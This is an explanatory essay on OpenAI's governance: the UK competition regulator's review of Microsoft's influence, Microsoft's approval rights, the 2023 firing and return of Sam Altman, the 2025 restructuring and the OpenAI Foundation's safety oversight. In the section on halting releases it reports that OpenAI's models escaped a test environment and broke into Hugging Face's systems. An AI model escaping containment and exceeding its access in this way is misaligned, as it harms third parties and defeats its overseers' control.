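Even so, leaving would have been very expensive for Microsoft. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on investments and acquisitions, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by June 2026, including the investment itself, data centres and the cost of running OpenAI's models. He put Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion up to March 2025. Microsoft could have found other uses for the data centres, but Altman had good reason to doubt any threat to end the relationship altogether.

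### The CMA's question

The CMA began looking at the partnership in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff. The CMA launched its formal inquiry only on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). During those 15 months, the two companies changed several of the terms the CMA was examining.

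The CMA asked only whether Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had grown into de facto control. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. This admission carried little risk, because it was too late for the CMA to review the 2019 deal. The CMA had decided not to investigate that deal at the time because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about the new agreement, and the CMA again decided not to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft's level of control had not changed.

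An investor whose power grows slowly can escape review under UK merger law. OpenAI was too small to interest the CMA when Microsoft first acquired material influence over it. Once OpenAI was important, the CMA could have acted only if Microsoft had moved up to de facto control, because more influence of the same kind did not count as a new merger.

OpenAI first told the CMA's inquiry that Microsoft did not have even material influence over it, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs" and giving examples of Microsoft using that position as leverage. The CMA removed the inputs' names from the published decision to protect commercial secrets.

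Each account suited OpenAI at the time. In 2023, a finding of control might have threatened a partnership OpenAI relied on. By late 2024, OpenAI wanted Microsoft's cooperation in changing its structure, and a regulator could help it bargain. But the CMA also had internal documents from both companies, many of them written before the inquiry began.

### What the CMA found

The CMA found that Microsoft had few formal investment and governance rights. Its vetoes were mostly typical protections for a financial investor. But internal documents showed that senior managers were in regular contact and that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The published decision leaves out what Microsoft asked for in those cases, so readers can't judge how much OpenAI gave up.

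Microsoft's financial influence also had limits. In December 2023 it gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board, but it lost that right the following July. The board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from several investors, including Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks. The CMA concluded that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for money.

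Microsoft could put more immediate pressure on OpenAI through its supply of compute. OpenAI's demand for compute grew quickly, and for years it could buy only from Microsoft. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of supply might weaken OpenAI's incentive to act independently. An action by Microsoft, again omitted from the published text, affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

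In January 2025 Microsoft loosened this exclusivity. It kept the right to be asked first when OpenAI wanted new capacity, but OpenAI could buy from others whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The CMA took these changes into account and still found that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

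The CMA's third subject was intellectual property, including contract terms that required one company's consent to some of the other's commercial plans. The CMA contrasted both companies' initial accounts of these terms with "numerous instances" in their internal documents. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the competitor built its own product using OpenAI's API. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI decided against another project, which the CMA does not identify.

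OpenAI also did things that Microsoft is unlikely to have welcomed. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said directly targeted Microsoft's business customers. In 2024 it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, which competes with Microsoft's OneDrive. It also made a deal with Apple, though Microsoft seems to have been content with that one. Microsoft gave the CMA many of these examples because they helped its case, but the launches were public.

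The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI, rather than de facto control, because Microsoft could push OpenAI towards Microsoft's objectives but could not determine what OpenAI did. OpenAI had found new investors, sought compute elsewhere and made deals with third parties even when this didn't suit Microsoft.

The CMA relied particularly on the recent changes to compute supply in reaching this conclusion, which it applied to the partnership "in its current form". It did not decide whether Microsoft had de facto control in 2023, when OpenAI had no other supplier and far fewer other sources of money. Because it found no change of control, it had no power to consider whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said explicitly that its decision did not rule out competition concerns.

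The CMA's decision is even less informative about OpenAI's mission, because the CMA was examining commercial policy. The published text gives no example of Microsoft making OpenAI release a model sooner or test it less. If Microsoft had pressed for a faster launch that OpenAI's executives also wanted, the CMA would have found no disagreement.

### A veto that Microsoft never used

Wetter testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but acknowledged that it had effective approval rights over major transactions. Both statements can be true, because an investor can hold approval rights without being able to vote for directors.

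According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of limited partners (the outside investors) holding a majority of the capital contributed. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and a merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital, so it could block any of them alone. At one point its share reached 98%.

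Such a veto matters for the mission as well as for commercial deals. The nonprofit's directors could have ordered the business to stop a project. But under the terms in the memo, they would have needed Microsoft's consent to dissolve or merge it, even if they had decided that it was too dangerous to continue or would be safer as part of another lab.

Wetter said that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. Microsoft's supporters can reasonably take this to mean that the veto had no effect, but OpenAI might have proposed only what it expected Microsoft to accept.

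Suppose OpenAI considers ten transactions and Microsoft would refuse four of them. If OpenAI can predict this, and a refusal would mean delay and lost goodwill, it requests approval only for the other six and gets it every time. The veto has then prevented four transactions without Microsoft ever using it. Microsoft would also have a perfect record of approval if it had been willing to accept all ten. Wetter's statement fits both cases, so we can't use it to determine which one is true.

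In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year, so every month spent negotiating for Microsoft's consent increased the pressure on OpenAI.

The two companies bargained over how large a stake Microsoft would get. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. An investor exchanging a fixed claim for shares gets a larger stake when the valuation is lower. For instance, a $50 billion claim would be 41% of a company worth $122 billion but only 14% of one worth $353 billion. The companies settled on 32.5%, which later fell to 27% as others invested. The deal also removed the caps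 on Microsoft's profits and committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Azure services.

When the deal closed, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported the OpenAI board's plan to form the new corporation. Microsoft's records would list this as another request it had not rejected.

Microsoft's consent to the restructuring does not explain all of these terms. Microsoft also gave up its right to be asked first about new cloud capacity, and it had valuable claims to exchange that did not depend on the veto. But OpenAI had complained to the CMA in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position over the restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA regarded the veto as an ordinary investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

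The new investors and rival products show that OpenAI often acted independently, but they are weak evidence that the veto was harmless. Launching a product was not among the major decisions in the 2019 memo, so OpenAI could launch ChatGPT Enterprise without Microsoft's approval. Microsoft probably wanted the same thing as OpenAI on many matters that did need approval, such as raising money to expand, so the veto may well have made no difference to those decisions. The evidence suggests that the veto did strengthen Microsoft's bargaining position in the 2025 restructuring.

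Choosing a chief executive was evidently outside these approval rights, because the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 without consulting Microsoft.

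## Why could OpenAI's board not make its dismissal of Sam Altman last?

At the start of November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They owned no shares in OpenAI. With Sutskever they had a majority, and on Friday 17 November the four dismissed Altman. By Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back.

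### Five days in November

In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit.

The CMA found that Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did. Nadella testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He thought a director should have called Microsoft first, since it was OpenAI's largest investor.

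OpenAI's other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, tried to get Altman reinstated. He returned to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday, but the directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman would lead a new AI research lab inside Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to move to that lab unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. By the end of the day, 747 of about 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). One of them was Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. The other three directors refused both demands, and a person with knowledge of the negotiations said the three were prepared to find out whether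 the staff would really leave.

Early on Tuesday, Kevin Scott of Microsoft publicly confirmed that the company would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to join. At 10:03 that evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

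### Did Microsoft force the directors out?

Microsoft's contracts gave it no say over who ran OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft had only a very limited number of direct contacts with OpenAI's board, between one Microsoft executive and one director. It concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. The published part of the CMA's account mentions no threat to withhold money or compute.

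Microsoft's influence came from its offer to hire OpenAI's executives and staff. According to The American Bazaar's report on Nadella's testimony, Microsoft began preparing to take them in almost as soon as the board dismissed Altman. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella told the jury. He feared that Altman and Brockman would start a new company or go to Google or Musk's xAI. That fear would have been a good reason to make the offer even if Nadella hadn't cared who ran OpenAI.

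The offer was easy to believe because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers that ran it, so it could have accepted the result. Nadella said publicly on Monday that he would support Altman at either company. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, argued that Altman's return was still better for Microsoft, because hiring most of OpenAI's staff would have looked to regulators like a merger. If that is right, Microsoft got the outcome it wanted by making an offer it preferred not to carry out.

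### What the employees stood to lose

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale. Thrive was leading a purchase of shares from staff and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The deal had been expected to close within weeks, according to a report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell either no longer expected a sale or expected a lower price, according to a report quoted by The Loadstar. After Altman returned, the sale was set to go ahead again. Heeter and Clark put its size at up to $1 billion, and possibly more, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If current employees had sold all $1 billion, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each.

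Employees who cared only about money had a strong reason to sign the letter but much less reason to carry out its threat. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $1 million if Altman returns, $300,000 if he doesn't but most of the staff stay, and nothing if most of them leave. If she expects her colleagues to stay, leaving costs her $300,000. If she expects them to leave, her shares are worthless either way and she may as well go too. Her decision therefore depends on what she expects her colleagues to do, and a public list of signatures is a good way to change that expectation.

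McKay, in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, recorded more than 650 signatures before noon on Monday, more than 700 by 2:11 p.m. and more than 737 by 7 p.m. The last people to sign knew that nearly all their colleagues already had, and some may have worried about standing out if they didn't. The final figure of 97% therefore probably overstates how many employees would have signed on their own.

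Some employees also had reasons unrelated to their shares. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed the letter because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The signatories accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". Both sides appealed to the mission, and we can't tell from a signature whether an employee was motivated by the mission, the money or a liking for Altman.

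Fortune (2023) reported that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the staff's letter, though the CMA says that OpenAI's staff and executives organised it.

### A decision the directors didn't explain

The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Employees complained in their letter that they had asked for specifics many times and that the directors had "never provided any written evidence", according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation either, and called the board's handling of the matter "amateur city".

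At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

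This secrecy helped the directors act, but it left them with no allies afterwards. They couldn't sound out senior staff, prepare Microsoft or check the evidence with the people it concerned. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also included claims he had heard only from her, and hadn't checked, about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. He later described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

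Relying on Murati also made it harder for the board to defend its decision. The directors had made her interim chief executive, so she was the obvious person to explain to employees why Altman had to go. Toner later complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced their decision. By early Monday, Murati was texting Scott that she and others were close to getting the board to resign. Publishing the memo would probably have exposed her as its main source.

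A proper explanation might have won over some employees, but Sutskever's behaviour is a reason to doubt that it would have saved the decision. He knew the evidence better than anyone, since he had compiled it, and he still changed sides within three days. The Irish Times reported that staff had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend. He had not been a dependable ally before the dismissal either. At one point that autumn he had supported removing Toner from the board, after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic.

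Better preparation might have helped more than a better statement. The directors had no permanent successor ready, and they began looking for a partner only after the dismissal, when they discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks soon collapsed over what he called practical obstacles. He recalled that Toner had suggested the merger and that the other directors were much keener than he was. Toner replied that both claims were false, Marketing AI Institute reported.

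Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. That is plausible, although a slower process would have given Altman more time to find out and respond.

### What if Microsoft had made no offer?

The CMA thought that Altman "may not have been reinstated" without Microsoft's active support. The order of events fits this. On Sunday the directors were already under pressure from investors and executives, and they responded by appointing Shear. They gave in only after Microsoft had offered jobs to all employees and nearly all of them had signed a letter threatening to accept. But the letter came only hours after the offer, so we can't separate their effects.

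Altman had possible backers besides Microsoft. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI's investors might fund a new company. Rivals were also trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, and Salesforce's chief executive offered to match their salaries. But a new company would have had to find compute and build its models from scratch, and few employers could have hired 700 people at once. Without Microsoft, employees would probably have left in smaller groups over weeks or months. The directors would have had time to appoint a permanent chief executive, explain themselves and persuade some people to stay.

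Microsoft's offer also changed what the directors could achieve by refusing to reinstate Altman. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" as long as he didn't control artificial general intelligence.

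If OpenAI's mission is to make sure that powerful AI benefits everyone, a director of the charity can argue that having no OpenAI could be better than having one its board can't oversee. That argument is much weaker if the same people will continue the same research at Microsoft, under Altman and with no nonprofit above them. The directors would then have sacrificed the company without gaining any control over the technology. This would have been a good reason to give in, but nobody has published evidence that it was why they did.

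The dismissal probably failed because of all three causes together. The directors gave in to the staff's threat to resign, Microsoft's job offer made that threat believable, and the directors' silence left them with almost no support. Because all three were present at once, this case can't show which would have been enough alone. It also can't show what would happen if a board dismissed a chief executive over a specific danger, published the evidence and had a successor ready.

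The episode shows a limit of formal control. The directors had the legal right to choose who ran OpenAI, and they used it twice in three days, but they could not make anyone work for the person they chose. Nobody outvoted them, and although some investors considered suing, the directors agreed to leave before any court could rule.

### Who picked the new directors?

While negotiating his return on 21 November, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Musk's lawyers used the texts at trial as evidence that Microsoft influenced a board on which it had no formal role. The candidates' names were redacted in an earlier release, but GeekWire published many of them in May 2026 from an unredacted version. The table shows the most informative cases.

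| Candidate | Response in the thread | Joined the board? |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google's cloud business | "strong, strong no" from Scott | No |
| Bing Gordon, formerly on Amazon's board | Scott suggested him; Nadella pointed out his Amazon connections | No |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | "great" from Scott; Nadella liked the message | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Yes, in March 2024 |
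| Larry Summers | Altman proposed him; Smith thought him "too risky a proposition" | Yes, in November 2023 |

Nadella acknowledged that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI, which is a commercial reason for keeping someone off a charity's board. He also testified that Altman's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

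It mostly seems to have done so. GeekWire names 13 outsiders whom the group considered before Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Of these, only Desmond-Hellmann ever joined. The staff arguably did better. Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus* reported that their letter had asked for two new independent directors, Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd, and they got Taylor. The rejections are harder to assess because, although neither of the candidates Nadella opposed joined, most of those Microsoft liked didn't join either.

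In his messages, Altman called the three-person board "bullshit" but wanted to save the company, and he asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it". He evidently thought he needed their acceptance, even though no contract required it. He also seems to have been conceding to the departing directors. They had kept one of their own on the board and Altman off it, and he had to face an investigation. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also found that Microsoft's role in choosing the board was "not decisive".

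Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". One would expect an investor to want this, and it is a narrower aim than the nonprofit's mission.

At the time, Meyer expected Microsoft to gain "much more of a foothold" in OpenAI's decisions, and reported that Microsoft wanted a seat on the enlarged board. It got only the right to send a non-voting observer, and that right ended in July 2024. In its decision, the CMA wrote both that Microsoft "relinquished" the right and that it "was removed", so it isn't clear who wanted the arrangement to end. The CMA had been looking into the partnership for seven months by then, and the suspicion caused by having an observer may have outweighed the benefit to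 Microsoft.

### What the outside review found

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board. It did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

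According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and didn't foresee that the company would become unstable. They acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

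That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to do it. According to the summary, the directors' public statement also "accurately recounted" their reasons, but readers can't tell whether WilmerHale thought Altman had in fact misled them. The committee that received the report belonged to a board formed as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

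Toner and McCauley have described the problem differently. When the summary came out, they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024). In video testimony played at the 2026 trial, Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour, Fortune (2026) reported. She said the pattern involved Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and "his manipulation of board processes", as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Scott, of Microsoft, gave colleagues a more personal explanation two days after the dismissal. He wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss", in an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization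 is at stake* (2026).

These accounts make the dismissal a poor test of whether a lab would give up money for its mission. The directors said they couldn't oversee a chief executive they didn't trust, which could happen at any company. They weren't trying to stop a product or turn down a contract. But a board whose job is to protect a mission can't easily separate trust in its executives from the mission, because it depends on them to find out whether a model is safe.

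One section of Sutskever's memo, for example, accused Altman of misleading Murati, in connection with the GPT-4 Turbo model, about a colleague's opinion of the DSB, a body that reviewed models for safety before release. Sutskever never asked the colleague about it. He testified in 2025 that he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

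## What can the OpenAI Foundation do now?

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 sat on the board of a nonprofit that governed OpenAI's business directly. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that arrangement. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explained that the nonprofit would have kept some shares, but no more power over the business than any other minority stockholder. The statement came from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the plan.

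The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce the duties of charities, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. They act on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired financial advisers to examine the plan. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October 2025, they agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for 20 commitments.

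OpenAI told Bonta that "many potential investors" declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. If so, investors who turned OpenAI down helped bring about the restructuring. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that the old structure limited OpenAI's fundraising. But at least one large investor, SoftBank, cared enough about the structure to bargain over it.

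### What the nonprofit gave up

The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it more shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

In exchange, the nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. Whether this was a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table assumes the caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in total, but OpenAI has never published the true figure. The table also leaves out the warrant, later share issues and the small stake the nonprofit had before.

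| OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the Foundation gains from the trade if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion and loses if it pays out more. The warrant offsets some of the loss at the highest payouts. Obsolete cites a report that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a value of $5 trillion.

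Altman said the caps made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete replied that investors had little reason to fight the caps unless they thought OpenAI might reach them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history and argued that control of the company was worth 20–40% of it, even before counting the profits above the caps. His argument about control is weaker than his complaint about the caps, because the Foundation kept much of its control. OpenAI had introduced the caps for the case in which it made more money than any company before it, and the public would now get much less in that case.

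New shares have since diluted both the Foundation's stake and Microsoft's, but OpenAI has not published newer percentages. The February 2026 funding round alone would have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22.6%, if it bought none of the new shares. The stake was still worth close to $200 billion in September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), because OpenAI's valuation had risen.

### Who can remove a director?

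The Foundation's special rights over OpenAI Group's board come from Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It also has the power to remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole".

Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group's charter, the legal document that sets its rules, lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. They can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation appoints the replacements, so investors can't choose who succeeds a director they remove.

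They would also struggle to win the vote. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 22.6%, holders of 86% of the other shares would have to vote against the director. Based on the latest published stakes, they would need both Microsoft and SoftBank on their side. The Foundation's protection will weaken as OpenAI issues more shares. At a 10% stake, for instance, the Foundation would lose if holders of 74% of the other shares voted against it.

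Stockholders can't abolish the Foundation's rights by vote alone. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell the company or its main assets, or to amend its charter in a way that singles out the Class N shares for harm. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares or create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors. These protections last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board alone decides whether to give them up.

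The board would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction of the Class N rights. The attorney general could use that time to go to court, but could not veto the decision. The notice rule will matter if OpenAI goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights will survive that.

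Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. OpenAI Group's bylaws of October 2025 require two-thirds of its non-employee directors to vote for it, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks's summary of an analysis by the Columbia law professor David Schizer. The board now has eight such directors, so any three could keep Altman in his job. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing the directors who protected him, but most of the eight also sit on the Foundation's board.

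### What directors may consider

OpenAI Group's charter requires directors deciding on safety and security to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain regards this requirement as one of the most important things the attorneys general won.

The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a safety question, and OpenAI has not published how it decides this. Suppose the directors must choose between launching a model in March, ahead of a competitor, and launching it in May after more tests. They can consider the revenue from the two extra months if they treat this as a question of product timing, but not if they treat it as a safety decision. The rule also doesn't explicitly cover other matters on which money and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

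Even on a clear safety question, a director can argue that OpenAI must stay ahead to make AI safe, and that a delay would help a less careful company. The rule allows this argument because it is about the mission, yet it can lead to the same launch date as an argument about revenue. The rule is more useful to directors who already want to be cautious. If a stockholder complains that a delay was expensive, they can answer that the charter did not let them consider the expense.

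The attorneys general also had OpenAI Group commit to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Keeping this promise could be very expensive. But the promise isn't in the legal charter, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be before it could legally bind OpenAI Group.

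The Foundation also lost its authority to govern artificial general intelligence, which had been central to OpenAI's original design. Because the nonprofit held that authority and Microsoft's licence excluded such a system, the nonprofit might have decided not to sell it at all. Since the restructuring, the Foundation has had no special right over such a system beyond its powers over safety and the choice of directors.

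### How could the Foundation stop a release?

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a written procedure for assessing dangerous abilities, to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose it has built a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still intervene after that decision.

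| Who | Can they stop the release? |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | No. It can only recommend safeguards or advise against release |
| Chief executive or his designate | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee | Yes, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds |
| OpenAI Group's board | Yes, by overruling the chief executive |
| The Foundation's full board | Indirectly, by replacing OpenAI Group's directors |

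The committee matters most when the Safety Advisory Group has doubts about a model and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. If the chief executive refuses to release the model, the committee has nothing to halt. The committee may halt a model even if it has passed every internal test, so executives can't stop it from doing so by showing that they followed the procedure.

The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the committee as having an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group and in a September 2024 board resolution. OpenAI has published neither, so outsiders can't tell whether a release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. The committee could halt a release under either arrangement, but its power would be much weaker if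 it had to object, because it would have to find out about a problem in time. If its consent were required, executives would have to bring every model to it and answer its questions.

It is also unclear how much power the committee has before a model is ready for release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still testing them, so halting a release would not have prevented the attack. The committee can require safeguards and may oversee safety practices in "model development" as well as deployment, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether it can order OpenAI to stop training or testing a model.

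The Preparedness Framework doesn't help settle this. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI hadn't updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring. It therefore described neither OpenAI's two boards nor the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework after the Hugging Face attack.

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

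Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance", and it does make disputes between the two boards unlikely. But when the Foundation considers whether OpenAI Group's directors have neglected the mission, most of its board members are judging their own conduct.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman. According to Obsolete, watchdog groups found that Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its success. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI features as customers on its website. The agreement with California requires most of OpenAI Group's directors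 to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

Two members of the Foundation's board have no vote on OpenAI Group's board. One of them, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He may attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives everything its directors receive. This arrangement is an improvement on the committee OpenAI announced when Kolter joined, which included Altman.

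The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano joined its board and the committee in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, and he later evaluated advanced models for the US government. His appointment met a condition that OpenAI had a year to fulfil. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Since he published that view on joining, he is unlikely to approve every proposal the executives make.

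Kolter and Christiano can't outvote the other nine directors, and every other member of their committee also has a duty to OpenAI Group. But they can ask questions or resign publicly, and either would be awkward for OpenAI while two attorneys general are watching.

### Who works for the overseers?

Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that the right to overrule executives is of little use to directors who know much less than the executives do. On paper, the Foundation is well protected against this lack of information. OpenAI Group must give it reasonable access to models, research and employees free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

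In practice, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that anyone at the Foundation worked on overseeing OpenAI Group. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but Not For Private Gain knew of hires only for grant-making and general operations. The Foundation had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The safety researchers do work at OpenAI Group, but "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a body with the power to halt releases.

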